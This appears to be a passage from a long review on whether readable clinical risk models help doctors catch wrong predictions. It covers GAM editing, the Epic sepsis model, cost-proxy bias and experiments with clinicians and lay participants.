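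Creatinine shows a similar peak. In the newest records, risk was highest at levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that, while the use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6. The researchers suggest that more patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from the treatment the sickest patients already get. This hypothesis would need to be tested in a trial, because people on long-term dialysis often have very high creatinine even when they are stable, and they could account for part of the fall.

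In the oldest records, risk rose abruptly at ages 50, 55, 60 and 80. The first three jumps had faded in the later records, but the one at 80 remained.

The researchers also automated part of the reading. For each possible jump, their program replaces the jump with a sloping line and compares how well the two versions of the curve fit the data. A separate test checks for places where a rising curve turns downwards. The program ignores curves that are lowest in the middle, since most measurements have a healthy range with danger on both sides. It can find a suspicious shape among hundreds of curves, but a person still has to explain it. Some jumps occur only because few patients had values in that range. Caruana and colleagues could not decide whether a jump in pneumonia deaths at age 86 came from doctors treating very old patients differently or from chance.

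In his lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human behaviour or policy, and that models gain accuracy on standard tests by learning such patterns. He advises people in health care not to use linear or logistic regression at all, because "they're not accurate and they lie". That is an exaggeration, since the differences in accuracy are often small. But it shows that Caruana, one of the best-known advocates of readable models, favours curves over the linear models that clinicians mostly use. Curves take longer to read than a table of weights, but they show much more.

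### Editing a model by hand

Someone who finds a fault in a GAM can correct it by redrawing the curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that displays each curve and lets a user flatten a section, smooth it or force it to keep rising. The program shows how each edit changes accuracy and which groups of patients it affects. It also keeps a history of edits, so others can see who made each change and reverse it.

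In one session, a physician edited a model that predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis. The model had learned from 26,564 children at a large hospital and had an AUC of 0.865. Three researchers joined by video call and discussed each change. They edited three curves:

- **Temperature.** Risk peaked at 96°F (35.6°C) and was lower at 95°F, which has no basis in physiology, so the physician smoothed the peak away. Risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings a fever down before they treat for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip, in case it made feverish children look safer than they were.
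- **Breathing rate.** The physician made risk rise steadily above the normal range but kept a plateau at moderately fast rates. Many children breathe that fast because of asthma or a chest infection, and few of them need treatment for sepsis.
- **Blood pressure.** Risk fell again at very low pressures. Only 19 of the 5,000 children on screen had pressures more than 20 units below normal for their age, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the risk for them anyway, because a false alarm seemed less dangerous than a missed case.

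The last edit reflected a judgement about which mistakes matter more. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a prostate cancer model in the opposite direction, because false alarms do more harm there.

The team reports the effect on accuracy for only one edit. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, and the team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, because the edited model wrongly predicted that two survivors would die. The team also smoothed an abrupt rise in risk between ages 86 and 87 and removed the effect of asthma.

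Changing the predicted risk of 28 people in 5,000 should cause a loss about this small, but the loss cannot show whether the edit was right. The sample came from the patients used to train the model, and their outcomes already reflected their treatment. If doctors had been saving very old patients by treating them aggressively, a correct edit would make the model less accurate on those records. To find out whether edited models are safer, researchers would need to follow patients whose care depended on those models. Wang and colleagues said that a large hospital would adapt the sepsis model for use, but they reported no results from patients.

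### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 the health-records company Epic released what became the most widely used linear model in this field, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights that warned hospital staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it, but Epic kept the formula proprietary, so nobody outside the company could read or edit it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Karandeep Singh, who chaired a University of Michigan committee overseeing machine learning, began to investigate such products because their vendors disclosed so little about how they worked or performed.

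The Michigan team could not examine the model's weights, so it tested the model's predictions. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues followed 27,697 patients through 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) puts the claimed AUC at 0.76 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two Texas emergency departments, cites earlier research in which the model caught 33% of cases at the usual alert setting and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, 1,000 stays would include about 70 cases of sepsis, and the model would catch 23, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

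Much of the problem came from what Epic trained the model to predict. Its developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, although it was meant to warn them about cases they might miss. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis with little clinical meaning.

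A later Michigan study measured how much Epic's sepsis model depended on doctors' actions. The model's accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture (Becker's Hospital Review, *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). These figures appear to be AUCs, so 53% is barely better than chance. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs record doctors' own suspicion that a patient has sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

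If Epic had published the weights, readers might have found part of the problem. Antibiotics were among the inputs, and a critical reader could have asked why a program meant to prompt treatment used evidence that treatment had already begun. But the weight on antibiotics would presumably have been positive, as expected, so checking the signs of the weights would not have exposed the problem. The weights would not have shown the use of billing codes, which would have appeared only in a description of how Epic built the model.

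In 2022 Epic released a second version, which is harder to read. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. They set each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

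| Measure, lowest to highest of the four systems | First version (regression) | Second version (trees) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site and on every measure. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before any doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The comparison shows that an opaque model with a better design can outperform a linear one with a bad design, even in hospitals that had used the linear one for years. It does not show that trees are better than regression for sepsis, because Epic also addressed the earlier criticisms of its method and let hospitals tune the new model locally.

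The new version still raises many false alarms. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so no single setting would suit them all. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

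Outcome data have limits here too, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Their study therefore could not identify sepsis that doctors never treated. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan team published its results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the model.

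### Predicting cost instead of need

The choice of outcome did even more harm in a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program used past spending to judge how ill people were likely to become. Vyas and colleagues explain that the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white ones, so the program gave Black patients lower risk scores.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the program's scores with patients' medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than other patients with the same score. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 18% to 47%. The program did not use race as an input, so anyone inspecting it would have found no race term.

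Reading the weights would not have helped, as an invented example shows. A hospital spends $3,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient but $2,000 on each illness of a Black patient, because Black patients find it harder to get appointments. A model predicts next year's spending from last year's, with a weight of 1, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted spending is at least $9,000. A white patient qualifies with three illnesses, but a Black patient needs five. The model's only weight is positive, sensible and correct for predicting spending, so reading it would not reveal the fault. Testing how accurately the model predicts spending would not reveal it either. Finding the fault requires comparing the predictions with a separate measure of health.

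Editing a weight could at least partly repair the model with the asthma fault, but not this one. Its developers would have to choose an outcome closer to medical need and retrain it. Someone who read in the documentation that the model predicted cost might have suspected a problem, but would still have needed health records to show that patients with the same predicted cost were not equally ill.

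### Who does the reading

The people who found these faults were mostly physicians writing for journals, statisticians, and machine-learning researchers working with doctors. They had time, and most had access to data beyond the model. None of the cases began with a doctor noticing a strange weight while treating a patient, although clinicians persuaded some hospitals to drop race from their formulas.

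Experts who read the same curve can disagree about what to do. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model of loan repayment in which people with almost no debt looked slightly less likely to repay. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed it anyway, one to keep the curve simple and the other because it seemed wrong to penalise people for having no debt. The one who wanted a simple curve still worried about giving anyone this much control: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Another participant, who worked in health care, was used to deleting an input when physicians thought its curve looked wrong, which Caruana advises against.

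Readers can also examine a model closely without fixing its main weakness. The physician and three researchers who edited the children's sepsis model corrected peaks and dips in three of its curves. But the model had learned from the hospital's records to predict which children doctors would treat, and editing the curves could not make it predict which children had sepsis. Epic's first model had similarly learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise.

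## Whether people catch wrong predictions by reading the weights

The people who found those faults had more time and data than a doctor has at the bedside. To benefit from the weights, a doctor has to notice when a prediction is wrong, judge roughly how wrong it is, and still accept the predictions that are right. Researchers have tested these skills, but rarely all together. The people they showed actual weights to were mostly members of the public or data scientists, while studies of clinicians mostly used other kinds of explanation.

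### Apartment prices with the weights visible or hidden

The largest experiments used apartment prices rather than medical data. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues paid 3,800 people online to estimate what apartments in one part of New York had sold for, with help from a linear regression. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance.

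In the first, 1,250 people saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. Some people saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either two of the eight facts or all of them. A comparison group had no model.

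For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw a model with two weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so that model passed the test Lipton calls simulatability. But they followed it no more closely than people who had an eight-input model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

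The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, which was far too much. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A repeat with 750 people, using prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. The effect was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the repeat, but it was in the opposite direction from the usual claim that readable weights help people catch wrong predictions.

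Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the coefficients to notice that the apartment was odd. In another experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew that a model existed, and visible weights then did no harm. In the last experiment, half of 800 people saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people without the message worse at correcting the price, but made no significant difference to those who saw it. The evidence for the warning is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random within a single experiment, whereas the evidence for guessing first comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

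The researchers had found the model's weak spot by reading its weights. They saw that it added $350,000 per bathroom, so they looked for an apartment with too many bathrooms. Half the participants had the same number on their screens but made poor use of it. The researchers were experts checking the model with time to think about where it might fail, while each participant was checking a single prediction and had an estimate to give.

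It is unclear how far this applies to doctors. The participants earned a flat fee and had no expertise in property, whereas doctors know a good deal about pneumonia and care about their patients. On the other hand, doctors get interrupted, and most clinical models have more than two weights. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions for ordinary apartments, strayed furthest from those predictions and made the largest errors. The weight on the total number of rooms was negative because that input overlapped with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this may have confused people. A negative weight on creatinine might confuse a doctor in the same way.

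### Turning log-odds into risk

The apartment weights were in dollars, so another bathroom added the same amount to every price. Log-odds weights do not translate into risk so simply. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give the example of a weight of 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. Raising that input by one unit multiplies anyone's odds by 5:

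| Step | Person at lower risk | Person at higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 10% | 25% |
| Starting odds | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Odds after multiplying by 5 | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| New risk | 36% | 63% |
| Rise in risk | 26 points | 38 points |

If a hospital treated everyone with a risk above 50%, the same change would lead it to treat one of these people and not the other. Nobody could tell this from the weight without doing the calculation.

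Dervovic and colleagues tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan. Each participant saw the weights of a small logistic model, the values of its two inputs and the resulting probability. The researchers then changed one input and asked whether the probability would rise or fall, and whether it would change by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Most answers about the direction were right, since that requires only the signs of the weights. For the size of the change, the most common response was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few answers were correct.

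The test was harsh because nobody told the participants what kind of model they were looking at. Someone who knew the formula could have calculated the answer. But doctors rarely do that at the bedside, and these participants had more experience with models than most doctors have.

The difficulty matters when a doctor tries to correct a prediction. In the invented model for death in hospital, low blood pressure adds 17 percentage points to the risk at age 70. A doctor who remembered that figure and applied it to a 40-year-old would put the risk at 22%, when the model gives 11%. She would know that low blood pressure raises the risk but overestimate by how much.

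Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the curve that converts log-odds to risk with a straight line:

risk = 0.5 + z / 5.2

Here z is the sum of the model's terms. Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. A weight of 1.61 then adds 31 percentage points for everyone whose risk stays between those limits. Participants also answered questions about models in this form, and their share of correct answers on size was 23 to 50 percentage points higher. On lending and bankruptcy data, the change reduced accuracy very little.

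A model that turns every risk below about 7% into zero would suit medicine badly. The pneumonia project was looking for patients with about a 1% risk of death, and this model could not distinguish them from patients at 6%. Software can show how an input affects the risk more simply, by rerunning the model with that input changed and showing both risks. This works for both linear and opaque models.

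### Whole-number scores and over-reliance

With a points score, the doctor does less of this arithmetic because a table converts the total to a risk. But people may be less careful with a score because it looks simple. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model as a score and as a set of rules.

A points score and a rule can label every patient identically. Suppose a score gives 2 points for confusion, 1 for low blood pressure and 1 for fast breathing, and patients with 2 or more points are labelled high-risk. The equivalent rule is that a patient is high-risk if she is confused, or if she has both low blood pressure and fast breathing.

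People relied more on the score than on the rules, and their errors with it were more serious. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using fractional weights, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Rounding the weights could therefore lead people to accept more wrong answers even when the score predicts as well as before, and tests of accuracy would miss this. Ustun develops methods for building such scores, so the finding does not come from an opponent of them.

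*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024), a companion study, compared readable models with an opaque one. It accounted for each person's prior beliefs, because someone who already agrees with a prediction is not over-relying on the model when she accepts it. People still over-relied on the readable models, and did so more with some than with others that looked just as readable. Neither study tested clinicians, who may have stronger beliefs to weigh against a score.

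The apartment experiments showed that people can also use a model badly without over-relying on it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) gives little reason to hope that explanations would help people accept good advice. Its participants estimated probabilities with different kinds of help from a logistic regression. The researchers measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and the regression itself scored 0.178.

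| Help given | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model's recommendation | 0.173 |
| The evidence without a recommendation | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| The recommendation and the evidence | 0.201 |

The table gives no sign that adding evidence to a recommendation improved people's performance, and it does not show that the evidence made their performance worse, because the differences could be due to chance.

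### Planted faults and data scientists

Data scientists should be better than the public at reading a model, and they usually have more time than doctors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2020) planted faults in American census data and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave each of 11 data scientists a model and a tool for examining it. Six had a GAM with its curves plotted, and five had boosted trees with SHAP explanations.

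| What the researchers did to the data | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age | 4 |
| Entered education twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Cut weekly working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |

The false ages made the predictions jump at age 38. The researchers asked everyone directly about the relationship between age and income, but most people still missed the fault, even though it takes no special knowledge to doubt that income jumps at a single age. When asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, 10 of the 11 saw a problem.

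The participants did better with one tool than the other, but the comparison is weak because there were only 11 of them. A survey of 197 data scientists then found that many trusted the tools too much and could not accurately describe what the plots showed. They leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious in it. Some did so even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense, though this was less common among more experienced respondents.

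A later preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners supports this. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) found that participants with interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without them and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model, apparently because the tools gave them a reason to stop looking.

These results weaken, but do not refute, the argument that hospitals can rely on specialists to read the weights. The specialists who found the asthma rule and the odd sepsis curves worked in teams with physicians, discussed what they saw and could return to the patients' records. A data scientist answering a set of questions alone can do none of this. Still, a hospital cannot assume that someone has checked a model merely because a qualified person had access to its curves.

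### Clinicians given wrong advice

Experiments with clinicians have mostly used explanations of opaque systems. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment whose explanations came closest to a list of inputs. In it, 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. For example, they recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines advise against it for such patients.

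Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some with only the uninformative statement that the advice was based on diagnosis codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or with experts' rules of thumb for prescribing. A panel of five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. Without advice, the clinicians had an average score of 0.357.

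| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty statement | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with facts from the patient's history. They scored 0.298 with wrong advice alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the facts may not have made the bad advice more persuasive. They do not appear to have protected the clinicians from it, however. Accepting every recommendation would have given the clinicians a score of 0.667. With advice they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it, because wrong advice lowered their scores and correct advice raised them only a little.

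Familiarity with machine learning did not solve the problem. Clinicians who said they knew nothing about it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar. Yet the more familiar clinicians tended to choose worse drugs and be more confident in their choices.

The psychiatrists saw influential facts without their weights, and were given a recommended drug rather than a risk estimate. They also could not learn how a particular model behaved, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different one. A doctor who has used the same score for years may know where it fails. Still, many clinicians ask for a list of influential facts, and in a short consultation they would mostly take the same thing from a table of weights.

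University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians real cases of sudden breathing failure. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and without help they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced it.

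The researchers also trained biased models. One predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant areas, such as low-density bones, which are common in old age. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

This result applies only partly to linear models. A table of weights would show a doctor that the model uses age and how heavily it weights it, which a patch of colour over a bone does not. But pneumonia is more common in old people, so a positive weight on being over 80 would look right. To object, a doctor would have to know that the weight was too large, and the log-odds experiment suggests that few people can judge the size of a weight.

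### Insulin doses and language models

More recent studies have deliberately used bad explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first unaided, then with doses recommended by a neural network, and then with the recommended doses and a list of the facts behind them.

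| Help given | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanation's extra effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. Accuracy improved mainly among the four junior clinicians, while confidence rose among both junior and senior clinicians. They all saw the same cases three times, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

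In ten other trials of the system, the researchers shuffled the explanations without warning the clinicians, so that each fact had the wrong contribution. They asked experts to confirm that the results made no medical sense. The shuffled explanations helped less and in some cases made results worse, especially for the juniors. The evidence is limited because there were only eight clinicians and ten cases, and the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. But it suggests that inexperienced doctors may not reject reasons that an expert would find absurd.

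In the same study, He and colleagues adjusted the explanations to agree with what experts expected. In one original explanation, the combination of high blood glucose and a reduced dose lowered the recommended insulin. Doctors considered this wrong, so the researchers constrained the effect to be positive. The constraint changed the explanation but not the network's calculation, so a doctor who later found the explanation sensible would have learned little about whether the network's own reasoning was sensible. This cannot happen with a linear model, because changing a listed contribution also changes the prediction.

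The main result of a study on written reasoning was more encouraging. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone. Others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4, an older language model: a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

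Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues adopted 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of those that came without it. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists adopted far more of the wrong first choices in the ranked list, 63% to 80%. Whether the accompanying explanation was correct made little difference.

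Part of the improvement arose because the language model was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). Showing the reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong. The figures on wrong diagnoses rest on four to seven cases per format. Although the study is good evidence that the form of advice matters, it is weak evidence that reading reasons helps a doctor reject a bad answer.

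Other studies of medical images also had mixed results. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with several kinds of explanation, and the explanations in ordinary language led them to over-rely on the system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Showing which features of an image had influenced the model tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but its effect on their decisions and on over-reliance was unclear. Explanations that used similar past cases or familiar medical concepts did better in several studies. Of these formats, a list of influential features is the most like a table of weights.

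### Explanations that are quick to check

Some experiments have found that explanations reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people choose to engage with an explanation when it is worth the effort. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) concludes from this that an explanation helps if it makes checking the answer easier than accepting it.

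By that standard, a linear model's contributions should help with some errors and not others. Suppose a clerk enters the age of a 71-year-old woman with low blood pressure as 17. The invented model for death in hospital would then put her risk at 4% instead of 37%. A doctor could spot the mistake immediately from a display of the inputs, without seeing the weight on age. Deciding whether low blood pressure should add 0.9 or 0.6 to the log-odds is much harder, and no doctor could do it by glancing at the patient.

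People can also correct an error when told about it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with advice from a biased system. Those who saw a chart of how biased the advice was and which group it disadvantaged made fairer decisions, and the researchers conclude that they were deliberately correcting for the bias. These participants also rated the tool less usable, at 65 out of 100 compared with 73 for the advice without the chart.

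The chart, like the red message about bathrooms, pointed out a problem that someone else had already found. A hospital could do this for a risk model by warning doctors when a patient is unlike those in the training data, or when the model is known to underestimate risk in patients like her. Such warnings require testing, and they can accompany an opaque model as easily as a linear one.

### The clinician's own knowledge

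Supporters of readable weights can object that most of these experiments left out the expertise that makes reading them useful. A doctor can compare the weights with years of training, but someone paid $2.50 to price apartments has little to compare them with. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) says that a model's predictions should be explained in terms that clinicians can evaluate against their own knowledge. If a model predicted iron deficiency mainly from haemoglobin and ferritin, a protein that stores iron, a doctor would have grounds to trust it. Developers often assume that clinicians will make such comparisons. *Evaluation of short- and long-term mortality prediction*, for example, presents a logistic regression for hip-fracture patients as a more predictable structure that lets clinicians put its outputs in context, but does not test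 whether they do.

Some clinicians do check a model's reasons against what they know. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes kidney specialists, obstetricians and nurses using a system that showed how much each measurement counted. Two users raised objections that lay people could not have raised. A chief physician distrusted the system after it prioritised cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a case where that contradicted conventional knowledge. A nurse doubted that uric acid deserved so much weight.

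A third clinician was curious about a surprising weight, whereas the other two had been suspicious of theirs. She usually looked at albumin and potassium, but the system emphasised sodium and a hormone that controls calcium. She said this "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the research. The clinicians' comments do not establish which of them was right. A surprising weight can be correct, as in the examples of the simulated kidney patients and the blood marker. Clinicians' doubts would count as catching errors only if they doubted the model more often when its prediction was wrong than when it was right.

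The experiments with clinicians partly test the objection and give it little support. Explanations did not protect psychiatrists from wrong advice about antidepressants, or hospital clinicians from wrong advice about pneumonia, even though both groups knew the subject. The insulin study is more favourable, since bad explanations did less damage to the senior clinicians, but there were only four of them. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which novices tended to over-rely on AI because they were worse at detecting errors, while experts sometimes overrode good advice. Hospital staff in the interviews covered by *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* also worried that novices might follow whatever appears on the screen.

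A doctor's knowledge can also help her spot a questionable prediction without seeing the weights. If she expects a risk of about 5% and the model gives 35%, the gap is reason enough to look again. The weights can then help her find the cause, which might be a mistyped input or a fact she had missed. But if she sees the model's prediction and weights first, she may never form her own expectation. This would fit the apartment experiments, in which seeing the weights did no harm to people who had already made a guess. Asking doctors for their own estimates first would take extra time, and they might resent it, but it would use the knowledge on which the objection depends.

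### A trial with real coefficients

No published trial appears to have given clinicians a risk model's real coefficients, planted errors in its predictions and counted how many they caught. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) came close in one respect, because its 121 clinicians used a real points score. The Centor score estimates the chance of a bacterial throat infection from age, fever, cough, swollen glands and the state of the tonsils. The clinicians judged four patients with the score, then four others with an AI system that appeared to analyse photographs of the throat.

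Participants were more accurate with the AI but trusted the score more, which is a reason not to treat trust as a sign of accuracy. The comparison cannot show whether they would have caught errors, because the researchers made the AI right every time. It also put the score at a disadvantage. The score gave infected patients a risk of only 11% to 17%, which can be well calibrated for ordinary patients but was too low for this experiment, where half of the patients were infected.

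A better trial would start with a logistic regression that predicts something doctors already judge, such as the risk of death from pneumonia, and with real patients whose outcomes are known. The researchers would assign clinicians at random to see one of these displays:

- the predicted risk alone
- the risk and the patient's inputs
- the risk, the inputs and each input's contribution
- all of these, with a warning when the patient is unusual

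Comparing the displays with and without contributions would show how much the weights help beyond seeing the inputs. Half the clinicians in each group would also give their own estimate before seeing the model's.

The planted errors should vary, because weights cannot expose all of them:

| Planted error | What the contributions would reveal |
|---|---|
| A clerk has entered the wrong age | A contribution that is too small for the patient in the bed, though the input alone gives this away |
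| The patient's blood pressure has always been low | The term that the doctor should discount |
| The model treats asthma as protective | A negative contribution that most doctors would question |
| Every patient's risk is too high because the intercept is wrong | Nothing unusual |

Researchers would have to count both the wrong predictions that clinicians catch and the correct ones they reject. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 predictions are badly wrong and the other 900 are correct. Without the weights, clinicians reject 30 of the wrong predictions and 45 of the correct ones. With the weights, they reject 45 wrong ones and 90 correct ones. They catch 15 more errors but also reject 45 more correct predictions, so reporting only the errors caught would make the weights look like a success.

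Such a trial would not have to be very large. Each group would need to judge about 160 wrong predictions for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of errors caught. If each clinician saw 20 patients, two of them with wrong predictions, each group would need about 80 clinicians, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar. Jabbour and colleagues recruited enough clinicians for a trial of this size.

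These experiments may also be unrealistic. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that long series of test cases may make people complacent, so that experiments exaggerate over-reliance. Jacobs and colleagues made every third recommendation wrong, which could have the opposite effect by making people more wary. Researchers could reduce both problems by testing clinicians who already use the model and know roughly how often it fails, giving them a few cases at a time over several weeks.

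## Whether simple models are less fragile

Clinicians would have fewer wrong predictions to catch if simple models were more reliable than large ones, and supporters of simple models often say they are. The claim covers four problems with different causes:

- A trivial change to the input, such as a reworded sentence, changes the output a lot.
- The model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.
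- Training runs produce models that are equally accurate on test data but behave differently on other patients. Researchers call this underspecification.
- The model gets worse when patients, treatments or record-keeping change, which is known as dataset shift.

### What a linear formula guarantees

Anyone who has a linear model's weights can work out in advance how a changed input will affect the output:

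change in log-odds = β₁ × (change in x₁) + β₂ × (change in x₂) + …

A change of d in the log-odds can move the risk by at most d/4. In the invented model for death in hospital, a one-year error in a patient's age changes the log-odds by 0.05, so it moves the risk by at most 1.25 percentage points for any patient. Neural networks rarely have a useful limit like this. A small error in an input may change a network's output slightly for most patients and sharply for a few, and its developers have to find those cases by testing.

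The effect of an input error on a linear model can be predictable and still be large. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.3 per degree Celsius, and a nurse enters a normal temperature as 98.6, in Fahrenheit, instead of 37. The error adds 0.3 × 61.6, or about 18, to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 100 million and turns a risk of 5% into almost 100%. A linear model is especially vulnerable to this mistake because its log-odds keep rising beyond any temperature in the training data. A points score that gives one point for any fever would add only that point, and boosted trees would treat 98.6 like the highest fever in their training data.

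A doctor would probably notice a risk of 100%. She is less likely to notice if someone types 39.7 instead of 37.9, which adds 0.54 to the log-odds and raises a 20% risk to 30%.

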